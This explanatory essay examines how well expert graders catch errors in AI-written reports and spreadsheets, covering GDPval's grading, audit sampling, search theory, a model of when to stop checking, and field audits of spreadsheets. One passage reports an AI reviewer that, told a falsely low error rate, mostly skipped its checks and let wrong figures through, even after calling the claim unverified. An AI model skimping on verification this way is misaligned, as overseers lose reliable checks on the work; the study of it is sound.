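# How reliably experts find errors in long AI-written reports, spreadsheets and slide decks

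## What an expert reviewer has to check, and in how much time

In expert review of AI-made work, someone who does a kind of work for a living checks a report, spreadsheet, slide deck or similar product made by an AI system. Firms do this before sending such work to a client, and researchers do it to measure how good AI systems are at professional jobs. Researchers often use a blinded pairwise comparison, in which an expert ranks two unlabeled pieces of work for the same assignment, one by a person and one by an AI system. The AI's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers its work. That figure depends on the expert noticing what is wrong with each piece, and some errors take effort to see, such as a total that leaves out a row or a statistic with no source. Very few studies have measured how many of these errors experts find while grading AI work.

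A prominent test of this kind is GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable, the finished product the professional made. OpenAI's published human grading covers 220 of the tasks.

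The poster *GDPval*, which OpenAI's researchers made for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, includes a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The concierge has to write a PDF guide to booking the homes where new members stay while they buy or build their own. The task comes with two Word files, one with the booking steps and the other with screenshots. A grader who wanted to be sure the PDF was correct would check each step against the first file and each picture against the second.

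### What the grader receives and returns

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), graders work in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. They receive the request, the reference files and "two or more unlabeled work deliverables", then rank the deliverables by how well they fulfil the request, giving detailed written reasons. They also mark each AI deliverable as better than, as good as or worse than the other (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025). Graders are not asked to list errors, so a grader who has a clear preference after twenty minutes has no need to open the remaining sheets of a spreadsheet.

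For each model and task, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three samples of the model's work and had three graders judge each one, which makes nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model over the subset. The paper scores these comparisons in two ways. The headline result, 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, counts ties as well as wins (on the ICLR poster, the best model had reached roughly 74%, also with ties). The win rate in the paper's cost analysis counts only wins. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives both scores on its page for the benchmark.

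The researchers acknowledge that the blinding is imperfect. They removed model names from the file names but left style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who sees the same task more than once may also be able to identify the human deliverable, since it would be the one that reappears.

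### The time and the files

Three average times appear in the paper, and it is easy to mix them up.

| Average time | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Over an hour | One comparison, over all the grading of the subset | The researchers' summary of the grading |
| 109 minutes | A grader's first grading of a given task | Task-monitoring software |
| 404 minutes | An expert doing the task from scratch | The task writers' own estimates, which other experts in the occupation checked |

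The first two figures presumably differ because the grader has to read the request and the reference files for the first sample but not again for the next. At 109 minutes, the grader spends about 27% of the time the work itself took. That time has to cover at least two deliverables, so an even split leaves less than an hour for each, before subtracting the time spent on the reference files.

The 404-minute figure is uncertain. It matches the "average of 7 hours" in the paper's introduction, but an appendix table gives a mean of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes, for the same 220 tasks, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In that table, the median task takes five hours and the longest takes 100. The paper reports grading times only as averages, so readers can't tell how much longer a grader spent on the 100-hour task than on a half-hour one.

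In the ICLR version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues report paying graders at least $40 an hour and sometimes offering bonuses to raise output, subject to quality checks. Staff monitored the average time per item, and reviewers flagged work that looked low-effort. The description of these conditions includes no time limit. The monitoring could have discouraged rushing as easily as working slowly, but the bonuses rewarded grading more items.

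The researchers also use the 109 minutes in an estimate of how much time AI could save, and that estimate has an assumption about error-finding built into it. An expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the task alone if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R the review time, w the win rate and H the time the expert needs alone. For GPT-5, w is 39.0% (wins only) and M comes to about four and a half minutes, so the sum is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or roughly 360 minutes against 404. The researchers report this as a speed-up of 1.12 times. In the formula, a deliverable that passes review costs nothing more. If the reviewer has overlooked a wrong total, the time and money it later costs do not appear anywhere. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they write that the analysis leaves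 out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

The median task in GDPval's 220-task subset has one deliverable file and one reference file, and three quarters of the tasks have no more than one deliverable file and two reference files. The largest deliverable has 36 files. The paper's introduction gives 17 as the maximum number of reference files for a task in the subset and 38 for the full set of 1,320 tasks, but the appendix table on the subset gives 38. The average grading times therefore describe mostly single-file work and are a poor guide to how long anyone spent on a package of a report, a spreadsheet model and a slide deck. File counts are also a weak measure of how much there is to check, since one workbook can hold a dozen formulas or ten thousand.

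About a third of the tasks need no reference file (67.7% need at least one). For those tasks, the grader has no client file to check numbers against and has to rely on professional knowledge or look things up.

### Five kinds of error in one small budget

Reviewers have to do different things to find different kinds of error, and one invented example can illustrate all the kinds that matter here. A charity asks for next year's budget for a twelve-person field office, as a workbook with a one-page memo to the board. It supplies a staff list with salaries, last year's travel log and its finance policy. It wants the total, a recommendation on whether the budget fits the board's limit of $900,000, and a second version of the budget in which the main grant is 10% smaller. The finished workbook shows a total of $830,000, and the memo recommends approval.

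The salary formula adds up rows 2 to 12, but the twelfth employee, who earns $52,000, is in row 13. The author meant to include everyone's pay, so this is a slip, a mistake in carrying out a correct plan. The total looks normal on a printout, so to find the slip the reviewer has to click on the cell and read the range, or add up the salaries on the staff list again.

The travel budget contains a logic error, meaning a wrong formula or method carried out as the author planned. Last year staff took 90 flights at an average of $1,000 and 10 train journeys at an average of $400. The workbook multiplies the midpoint of the two averages, $700, by 100 trips, which gives $70,000. The correct figure is $94,000. Clicking on the cell helps less here, because the formula is the one the author intended. The reviewer has to consider whether the method makes sense, and then redo the sum from the travel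 log.

The workbook also includes twelve new laptops at $1,500 each. The finance policy allows the office to spread the cost of equipment over three years only if a single item costs more than $5,000. The workbook spreads the cost of the laptops anyway, charging $6,000 to the year instead of $18,000. The division is correct, and spreading costs is ordinary accounting. A misapplied rule like this is also a logic error, but a reviewer can confirm it only by checking a source outside the workbook, such as a policy, contract or tax code. An experienced accountant might suspect that there is a threshold, but would have to open the policy to learn what it is.

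In one sentence, the memo gives average travel spending at comparable charities as $81,000, to make the office look thrifty. The figure is fabricated. A reviewer could catch a miscopied figure with one look at its source, but to check this one they have to search every reference file and establish that the number is in none of them. Even then, it could have come from a public survey, so checking it properly means looking outside the files.

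The second version of the budget, with the smaller grant, is missing. No cell or sentence looks wrong because of this omission, so the reviewer finds it by going back to the request and checking off each item.

Correcting all three wrong amounts brings the total to $918,000, which is over the board's $900,000 limit. Correcting only one leaves the total under the limit, so a reviewer who fixes the missing salary and stops there will still approve a budget that the board should turn down. An error is material if it would change a decision or make the client send the work back. None of the three wrong amounts would change the decision alone, but the slip and the travel error together would. A client would probably send the workbook back for any of the five errors.

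### Counting what a reviewer finds

The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds only the missing salary and the missing second budget has found two of the five errors, a rate of 40%. Marking the correct pension contributions as wrong would be a false alarm. A detection rate means little without a count of false alarms, since a reviewer who queried every cell would find every wrong one.

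Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many errors there are. Researchers can plant errors on purpose (older papers call these "seeded" errors), which gives an exact count of the planted ones. But the experimenter chooses which errors to plant and where, so they may be easier or harder to find than the ones people and AI systems make. Natural errors, which were made unintentionally, avoid this problem, but their number comes from an earlier, more careful review, which may have missed some. Suppose a workbook has ten errors, the careful review found seven, and a new reviewer finds four, all among those seven. The reported rate will be 57%, but the true rate is 40%. A detection rate based on an earlier review is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

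The rate also depends on the kind of checking. In an inspection, the reviewer reads every item in order to find all the errors. In audit sampling, the reviewer checks some items in order to judge the whole, which can show that a workbook is mostly sound without the reviewer ever checking the salary formula. GDPval graders are told only to rank the deliverables and give reasons, not to inspect or sample them.

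Patwardhan and colleagues do not report what share of errors their graders found. The ICLR version gives no such figure where it discusses grading, agreement between graders or the models' failures, and neither do OpenAI's announcement and the ICLR poster. OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. For GDPval v2, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports gains of one model over its predecessor but does not describe how the grading works.

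The closest thing to an error count is a table in the ICLR version. A model sorted the graders' written reasons into categories, and factual errors came up for between 2.2% of samples (GPT-5) and 3.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The table shows only that graders rarely gave a factual error as a reason, which is narrower than Patwardhan and colleagues' conclusion that "factual errors are relatively rare across all models". It leaves out errors that graders missed or did not think worth mentioning. In the 2025 version, which sorted the reasons in a similar way, each sample got at most one label, so a deliverable with bad formatting and a wrong total would have counted under only one. The sorting also does not look very stable. Grok 4 was one of the two models with the fewest accuracy errors in the 2025 version, but it has more than Claude Opus 4.1 in the later table.

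When two experts judged the same sample, they agreed 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when only one calls a tie. This indicates how much a win rate depends on who does the grading, but not how many errors the graders found, because two graders who both overlook the short salary range and prefer the same budget count as agreeing fully.

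## What sampling and search theory say an hour of checking can find

Few researchers have counted the errors graders find, so an estimate of what an hour of checking can achieve has to start from theory. The arithmetic auditors use to judge a whole set of accounts from a sample also gives the chance that a reviewer's sample of figures will include a wrong one. Search theory links the time spent looking for something hidden, here an error, to the chance of finding it.

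### Checking 30 figures out of 300

Auditors rarely check every entry in a company's accounts. When they check a sample, the British standard, *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), requires that every item have a chance of selection. It is the national edition of International Standard on Auditing 530, issued by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates audit in Britain. Auditors of listed US companies follow similar rules in *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

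Both standards distinguish sampling risk from non-sampling risk. Sampling risk is the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion than the same procedure would have reached on every item. Non-sampling risk covers every other cause of a wrong conclusion, such as choosing an unsuitable procedure or examining a misstatement without recognising it. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor can test every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. According to the current text, good planning and supervision can make non-sampling risk negligible. An amended version of that paragraph takes effect on December 15, 2026.

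Auditors also decide in advance how much error they can accept, an amount called the tolerable misstatement. They leave a margin because misstatements that are each too small to matter can add up to a material one, as the missing salary and the travel error do in the charity's budget. The tolerable misstatement there can't be more than $70,000, the gap between the reported total and the board's limit.

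The chance of landing on an error is simple to work out. Suppose a deliverable has N figures, x of them are wrong, and a reviewer checks n of them at random. The chance that at least one wrong figure is in the sample is

1 − C(N − x, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only correct figures.

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each figure can check 30 in an hour. If a report has 300 figures, three of them wrong, and the reviewer picks 30 at random, the chance of picking none of the wrong ones is 270/300 × 269/299 × 268/298, or 0.728. The reviewer therefore has about a 27% chance of picking at least one. The chance of picking all three is 30/300 × 29/299 × 28/298, or about 0.1%.

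Now suppose the reviewer recognises only 60% of the wrong figures they examine. Each wrong figure then has a 6% chance of being found (10% × 60%), and the chance of finding at least one falls to about 17%. The 60% is an assumption, and the real rate may be lower or higher depending on the kind of error.

| Figures checked | Time at two minutes each | Lands on at least one of three | Notices at least one, recognising 60% | Lands on all three |
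|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 minutes | 14% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 30 | 1 hour | 27% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 2 hours | 49% | 32% | 0.8% |
| 150 | 5 hours | 88% | 66% | 12% |
| 300 | 10 hours | 100% | 94% | 100% |

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in a sample has learned less than it may seem. If 5% of a large set of figures were wrong, n random checks would all come out clean with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. A reviewer therefore needs 59 clean checks to say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the figures are wrong, or 99 if they recognise only 60% of the wrong figures they check. After an hour of 30 clean checks, a 300-figure workbook could still plausibly contain two dozen errors, even if the reviewer recognises every error they check.

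The PCAOB gives 5% as an example of a tolerable rate of deviations when an auditor tests whether staff followed a company's internal controls. That would be a poor target for a board paper with 300 figures, because it would allow 15 wrong figures and one could be enough to change the decision.

Auditors also use the errors they find in a sample to estimate the total. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatement projects $60,000 for the whole. By the same logic, one wrong figure in a sample of 30 suggests about ten in a workbook of 300. A reviewer who corrects that figure and approves the workbook has probably left other errors in it.

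Sampling from the deliverable can't reveal what is missing from it. The PCAOB advises sampling from a source that would include the omitted items, such as shipping documents to check for unrecorded sales. For the charity's budget, that means checking that the total includes each employee on the staff list.

### Why experts do better or worse than chance

Most experts would probably look first at the headline figures, so random sampling may not describe how they check. Auditors have formal methods that also favor large items. Under the PCAOB standard, they individually examine any item in which an error could by itself exceed the tolerable misstatement. The FRC's standard describes value-weighted selection, in which the auditor samples individual pounds instead of entries, so an entry of £10,000 is ten times as likely to be selected as one of £1,000.

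How much this helps depends on where the errors are. Suppose 20 of the 300 figures are headline figures, and the reviewer checks all of them plus ten others at random. If one of the three errors is in a headline figure, the reviewer will check it. If all three are elsewhere, the chance of checking at least one of them is about 10%, compared with 27% if all 30 checks were random. A wrong input deep in a workbook can still change a headline figure, but the reviewer has to rebuild that figure from the source files to notice.

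Errors in spreadsheets also spread. If one wrong exchange rate feeds 30 of the 300 figures, a random check of 30 figures has about a 96% chance of including at least one affected cell. A reviewer who reads only the formula in that cell will still miss the problem, because the formula is right and the input is wrong. A reviewer who does notice can use a practice from the FRC's standard. When misstatements share a common feature, the auditor may identify every item with that feature and check those too, which in this case can lead to correcting all 30 figures.

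### Searching against the clock

The sampling formula requires a list of items that each take about the same time to check, which a reviewer reading a forty-page report doesn't have. Search theory uses only the time spent checking, so it doesn't require a list.

Bernard Koopman, a mathematician at Columbia University, developed much of it. Koopman (1979), in *An Operational Critique of Detection Laws*, traces the first detection laws to the US Navy during and just after the Second World War. In the visual case, Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, treats looking as a series of "glimpses" that are essentially independent trials. If each glimpse has a small chance g of success, the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − g)ⁿ. Forrest (1975), in *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, shows how to pass from separate looks to continuous time.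 If the chance of success per minute stays constant, the probability of finding an error within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/k)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With k at 60 minutes, the first hour finds the error 63% of the time. A second hour adds only 23 percentage points.

The two theories nearly agree on the earlier example. If a reviewer is looking for one wrong figure among 300, takes two minutes per check and doesn't remember which figures they have checked, k is 600 minutes. They then have a 9.5% chance of finding the error in an hour, compared with 10% if they never repeat a check.

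Real searchers may be more orderly than random search assumes. In the NASA study *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, three observers looked for a single-pixel target on a simulated horizon. A model in which searchers don't remember where they have looked fitted one observer but failed for the other two. A model in which they make complete passes but sometimes miss the target was consistent with all three. For the two observers, the best fit was a recognition rate of about 70% each time they looked at the right spot. Three people looking for a dot are weak evidence about accountants, but the difference between the models matters for long reviews. Under the complete-pass model with 60% recognition, one pass finds 60% of the errors and a second brings the total to 84%.

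There is also no reason to expect every error to have the same k. One click exposes the short salary range in the charity's workbook, but finding the fabricated average in its memo takes a search through every reference file. Suppose half the errors have a k of 10 minutes and half have a k of 300. In an hour, a reviewer would find about 59% of the errors, including nearly all the quick ones, and a second hour would add less than eight percentage points. A reviewer who finds several errors early and then none for half an hour could easily believe the work is free of errors.

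The value of k may also change with the time allowed. *Search times and probability of detection in time-limited search* (2005), on work at a US Army laboratory, reports that the average detection time is shorter when searchers have a time limit. A k measured without a time limit may therefore be too long for a reviewer who has an hour.

In a blinded pairwise comparison, the hour has to cover two or more deliverables. With k at 60 minutes, spending half an hour on each gives a 39% chance per deliverable of finding an error in it, against 63% for an hour on a single deliverable. If both contain an error, the chance of finding both is about 15%. With three deliverables, the chance for each is 28%. Time spent reading the reference files lowers all of these chances, though the same reading helps with checking every deliverable in the set.

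### When it pays to stop checking

Koopman also asked how to divide limited searching between places. He concluded that a searcher should look only where the target is likely enough, and leave every place searched with the same remaining chance that the target is there, undetected. de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, extended the method to detection curves of any shape. Later researchers applied similar reasoning to factory inspection, and *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* derives the speed that balances the cost of time against the cost of errors.

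In *Counting the Bandages* (October 2026), Solomon Lijo, an independent researcher, applied the idea to people checking AI drafts. Lijo supposes that a draft has an error with probability q. An error takes F minutes to fix if the worker finds it, and takes up c minutes later, often of somebody else's time, if the worker doesn't.

After V minutes of fruitless checking, the chance that an error was there and has escaped so far is q × exp(−V/k). One more minute finds it with probability of about 1/k and saves c − F minutes. The worker should stop when that expected saving falls to one minute, which happens when the chance of an escaped error has dropped to

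q* = k / (c − F)

The best checking time is therefore k × ln(q/q*), or zero if q is below q*. In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, a fix takes 10 minutes and a missed error wastes 600 minutes, so q* is about 0.85%. If a model makes errors in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, checking them takes more time than it saves.

Above that threshold, the share of drafts that still have errors after checking doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. If 30% of drafts have an error, the worker checks for about 18 minutes, and if 3% do, for about 6. In both cases, errors get through in 0.85% of drafts. A better model reduces checking time but not the errors that get through, until it is good enough that the worker stops checking. For fewer errors to get through, errors must be easier to find (a smaller k) or the stakes must be higher.

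The threshold is much higher for a long deliverable. In the earlier example of one wrong figure among 300, with 60% recognition, k is 1,000 minutes. Using Lijo's times for a missed error and a fix, q* is above 100%, so checking figure by figure isn't worthwhile even if the reviewer knows there is an error. A missed error would have to take up about 17 hours more than a fix before checking was worth starting. This is a good argument for targeted checks.

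In this model, a worker who trusts the AI too much spends less time checking but loses more time overall. Suppose the true error rate is 30% and the worker believes it is 3%. The worker checks for 6 minutes instead of 18, and errors get through in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but after counting the time lost later to the extra errors, the worker is 33.5 minutes worse off. In general, a worker who believes the AI errs m times less often than it does loses k(m − 1 − ln m) minutes, provided the worker still checks a little. Too much distrust wastes less time. A worker who thinks the AI errs ten times more often than it does loses about 7 minutes.

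A worker has to know that q is below q* before they can stop checking. The rule behind the 59 clean figures also applies to whole drafts. If q* is 0.85%, the worker has to check 352 drafts and find them all clean.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a related model in which the worker also chooses whether to use the AI. According to Lijo, this model also links optimistic beliefs to worse work, but does not give formulas in minutes.

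### What happens when the assumptions fail

Lijo's results depend on five assumptions:

- A draft has at most one error that matters.
- Detection follows the exponential law.
- Repaired drafts are sound.
- The worker minimises total minutes, including the later cost of errors.
- The worker sets a checking time in advance and keeps to it.

Lijo tested some of these by simulation. With detection curves that speed up or slow down over time, the formula for checking time fails, and the rate of escaped errors drifts as the model improves. Even so, workers who over-trusted the model never took longer or let fewer errors through in any of 12 comparisons. If the worker instead stops at the first error found, errors escape slightly more often with a better model, in 0.84% of drafts when the model errs 2% of the time compared with 0.60% when it errs 30% of the time.

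The first assumption is the hardest to accept for long deliverables. The charity's budget has five errors, and a reviewer who stops after finding one sends out the other four. The fourth assumption is doubtful for graders in a test like GDPval. A worker who will have to clean up after a missed error has a reason to keep looking, but a grader never deals with the client, so c is close to zero. The model's best checking time is then zero too, and whatever checking graders do must come from professional habit or the threat of quality control. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would add unnecessary repair time.

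### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the predictions on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not evidence about people. Each one-page brief had nine figures from the quarterly filings of three companies, with either no error or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of one filing at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. In the prompt, each lookup took three minutes and each missed error lost ten hours, which makes a full check worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong.

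The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors when allowed one lookup, 48% when allowed three and all of them when allowed nine. Lijo takes this as support for the exponential law, which fitted a little better than a straight line. But the fit is loose (the fitted curve gives 28%, 62% and 95%), and the law assumes a search that never finishes, while this one was complete after nine lookups.

When the reviewing model was given the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of 120 reviews it made either no lookups or nine, switching close to the break-even point in its prompt. Understating the error rate had a clearer effect. Lijo took drafts of which 30% had an error and told the model that the rate was 3%. It then made about seven fewer of the nine possible lookups than when given the true rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. The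 model corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the harm came from not looking. An instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews the model labelled the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment used one reviewer model on one short task, with the costs written into its instructions. Lijo had planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the model that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. The planted errors also varied in difficulty. The reviewer caught 89% of the figures taken from another company, which appear twice in the brief, and 44% to 67% of each other kind.

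There is some evidence on whether people adjust their checking as the model predicts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which they did, engaging more with AI output when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more salient. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) had ten students inspect circuit boards while varying how common defects were and what mistakes cost. The students searched systematically and stopped after one or two complete scans, which was optimal under the economic model. But when there was only one fault to look for, their stopping time depended only on the type of fault. A grader who behaved that way would spend as long checking a good model's work as a poor one's, so a better model would produce work with fewer errors but save no checking time.

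## Field inspections of spreadsheets in use

How useful an hour of checking is depends on how many errors the file contains. Researchers and accounting firms have estimated this for spreadsheets by inspecting workbooks that organisations were already using. They did most of these inspections before 2010, on files made by people, so the results give a human baseline for comparisons of human and AI work such as GDPval's. The inspections don't cover reports or slide decks.

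### Panko's compilations

Raymond Panko has collected the results of field inspections of spreadsheets since the 1990s. In an early compilation, *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), seven audits found errors in 24% of 367 workbooks, but the most recent of them found errors in at least 86% of the workbooks inspected. Most of the older audits used methods unlikely to catch a majority of errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) lists only intensive inspections, which took several days per workbook. Two accounting firms, Coopers and Lybrand and KPMG, did about half of these, and Hicks, Lukasik, Butler, and Lawrence and Lee did the rest.

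| Inspection | Workbooks | How the inspectors worked | Workbooks with errors | Formula cells with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | 1 | Team of three, cell by cell | 100% | 1.2% |
| Coopers and Lybrand | 23 | Commercial review | 91% | Not reported |
| KPMG | 22 | Commercial review | 91% | Not reported |
| Lukasik | 2 | Rebuilt the model in other software | 100% | 2.2% and 2.5% |
| Butler | 7 | UK tax inspection | 86% | 0.4% |
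| Lawrence and Lee | 30 | Commercial review | 100% | 6.9% |

Together, the inspectors found errors in 94% of the 85 workbooks, but their criteria differed. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), KPMG called a workbook incorrect only if it had errors that would make a difference to decision makers.

The 6.9% in the last row is the weakest number in the table. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009) point out in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* that it counts "issues" reviewers raised on first drafts, which the developers then revised six times on average. These drafts, from Lawrence and Lee, made up 30 of the 43 workbooks in an earlier version of Panko's compilation, which put the average share of wrong formula cells at 5.2%. Without them, the average is 1.3%, based on only 13 workbooks. Leaving them out hardly changes the share of workbooks with errors, because 50 of the other 55 in the table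 have at least one.

The samples could also overstate or understate how common errors are. Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, notes that organisations may send auditors the workbooks they already suspect, or the ones they rely on most and have therefore checked more carefully.

### Fifty workbooks at about three hours each

Powell, Baker and Lawson, at Dartmouth College's business school, wanted figures that other researchers could reproduce. They collected 50 finished workbooks from consulting firms, a bank, a college, an energy company, a state agency and several websites, taking no more than five from any one source. They left out very small files and some with complex macros. They report in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (2008) that the median workbook had five sheets and 1,294 formulas. Most of the formulas were copies of others, and the two programs they used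 counted 105 and 193 distinct ones.

The auditors were business and engineering students and recent graduates with several years of Excel experience, who received about ten hours of training. They had only the workbook and could not question its author. They first ran Spreadsheet Professional, a program that mapped each sheet by marking every cell as a label, a number, a new formula or a copied one, so that cells that broke the pattern stood out. It also flagged cells that met any of 25 conditions, such as referring to a blank cell. A second program, XL Analyst, ran similar tests. The auditors then read every formula they had not yet reviewed and changed some inputs to see how the results changed.

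The inspections took an average of 3.25 hours per workbook, including the time to record the errors, and ranged from 0.8 to 15.3 hours. The median time per sheet was 25 minutes.

Under a broad definition of error, which included risky habits such as typing a number directly into a formula, 47 of the 50 workbooks and 1.79% of all formula cells had errors. When the researchers counted only wrong results, the figures fell to 43 workbooks (86%) and 0.87% of formula cells. Reference errors, where a formula points to the wrong cells, made up almost half of the wrong results, and logic errors made up about a third. The researchers warn that an auditor can rarely tell whether a bad formula came from careless typing or a misunderstanding, so these categories do not correspond closely to slips and logic errors.

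The researchers recorded how the auditors found each error. In the table below, one mistake copied across a row counts as a single error in the middle column and as several cells in the last column.

| Stage | Share of errors found | Share of wrong cells found |
|---|---|---|
| Maps of each sheet | 44.1% | 63.8% |
| Spreadsheet Professional's tests | 34.4% | 22.3% |
| XL Analyst's tests | 2.9% | 3.1% |
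| Reading the remaining formulas | 18.2% | 10.9% |

The order of the stages explains part of this. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who began by reading formulas would have found more errors that way. The tests were also a poor substitute for judgment, since about 90% of Spreadsheet Professional's flags were on cells without errors, and it did not flag 64% of the cells that had one. A grader who scrolls through a workbook in Excel has no map of it, so the auditors got more done in 3.25 hours than an ordinary reviewer would in the same time.

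### How small error rates compound

An error rate of 1% or 2% sounds low, but a workbook has many formulas. If a person writes each formula correctly with probability C, and the mistakes are independent, then N distinct formulas are all correct with probability Cᴺ. The chance of at least one error is

1 − Cᴺ

If each formula has a chance C of being correct, the chance that a spreadsheet has at least one error is 1 − Cᴺ, where N is the number of formulas. Copies don't count towards N, because a copy usually repeats whatever is right or wrong in the original. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) tabulates this chance correctly, but its text gives the formula as Cᴺ, which is the chance of having no error. With 98% accuracy per formula, the chance of at least one error is about 18% for ten formulas and about 87% for 100.

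Real workbooks vary widely in N. The best-known collection comes from Enron, the energy company whose emails became public during the investigation of its bankruptcy. Hermans and Murphy-Hill extracted more than 15,000 spreadsheets from those emails, and Panko cites their count of 20.3 million formula cells in the 9,120 files that had formulas. A few very large files raise the average to about 2,200 per file. *Enron versus EUSES* (Jansen, 2015) found a median of 128 formulas, of which 14 were distinct, and a quarter of the files had 50 or more distinct formulas. Jansen measured size and structure, and did not look for wrong formulas.

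| Distinct formulas | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99.5% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 18% | 5% |
| 14 (Enron median) | 51% | 25% | 7% |
| 50 (Enron upper quartile) | 92% | 64% | 22% |
| 100 (close to the median in the Dartmouth sample) | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Assuming that errors are independent can overstate how many workbooks contain one. If half of all workbook authors never made a mistake and the other half were 96% accurate, average accuracy would still be 98%. But only about 49% of workbooks with 100 formulas would have an error, compared with 87% if everyone were equally accurate. Errors do cluster in this way. In the Dartmouth sample, 68% of workbooks had wrong results in fewer than 2% of their formula cells, while the worst had them in 17%. The 94% and 86% figures are therefore better evidence of how many workbooks contain errors than any calculation from an average rate.

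### Whether most of the errors matter

Panko argues that a large workbook very likely has at least one wrong bottom-line value. An error in one cell passes to every cell that depends on it, so the result of a long chain of calculations is right only if every step is. KPMG's figure supports him, since the firm looked for errors that would matter to decision makers and found them in 91% of workbooks.

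Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, reached a milder conclusion by measuring what happened when they corrected each error. Five organisations each supplied five workbooks. Two researchers inspected each workbook independently, pooled their findings and discussed them with the person who had built it. They raised 381 issues and, after these discussions, counted 117 as errors, in 16 of the 25 workbooks.

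Correcting 47 of the 117 errors changed nothing, often because the wrong cell and the right one held the same value. Of the 66 errors for which the researchers could calculate a percentage effect, 47 changed the result by less than 10% and four by more than 100%. The largest error was worth over $100 million. The inspectors found no errors in any of the five workbooks from one small consulting company. The researchers conclude that devastating errors are rare and that few workbooks had errors that the people who built them thought would destroy their usefulness.

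This may understate the problem. The people who built the workbooks were judging their own work, and Powell and colleagues say it is a separate question whether the builders' sense of "close enough" was right. The researchers also measured each error separately, so several small errors that together changed a decision, like those in the charity's budget, would each look harmless. Even so, the paper's table shows that 11 of the 25 workbooks (44%) had at least one error that changed a number.

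Panko's argument about chains of calculations fits large financial models better than everyday files. The longest chain behind the median formula in the Enron files was a single step, although the longest in the collection had 1,205. Powell and colleagues also expected to find a few key outputs in each workbook but often found hundreds of results that fed into nothing else, so an error in one of them would not affect other cells.

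Much of the disagreement comes from which errors are counted. Errors of any kind turn up in about 94% of inspected workbooks, while errors that change a number turned up in 44% of the Dartmouth researchers' smaller sample. *Sarbanes-Oxley* reports that Panko interviewed two heads of spreadsheet auditing practices, and both gave data suggesting that about 5% of workbooks have what one called "show stopper" errors. Material errors are more common than show stoppers and less common than errors of any kind, but none of these studies measured their rate directly in a way that carries over to a GDPval task.

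Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, classified 121 published spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. They concluded that the serious ones stand out because somebody used the workbook for a binding decision, such as announcing an election count or setting a tax rate, and rarely because the mistake was large. Because the collection covers only failures that reached the press, it can't show how common errors are.

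In one of those cases, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, two Harvard economists, reported in 2010 that economic growth falls sharply once public debt passes 90% of GDP. Governments widely cited the finding to justify austerity. Herndon and colleagues later obtained the spreadsheet and found that the formula for average growth left out five countries because its range stopped before the end of the data.

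This is the same kind of error as the short salary range in the charity's budget, but it is harder to notice from the result. A sum that leaves out a row is too low, and someone who knows roughly what the total should be may suspect it. An average that leaves out five countries can be too high or too low and still look like a normal growth rate. Readers of the published paper could not see the range, but the critics had the working file and could see it by clicking on the cell.

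The case also bears on the dispute over whether errors matter. Thorne and Collins note that Herndon and colleagues had other objections to the paper's methods. Correcting the range error would therefore not have settled the argument about debt and growth.

### Why these audits can't give a detection rate

The total number of errors was unknown in all of these inspections, so the share that inspectors found cannot be calculated. Powell and colleagues say their procedure almost certainly underestimates the number of errors. Their auditors accepted suspicious formulas when they could not be sure the formulas were wrong.

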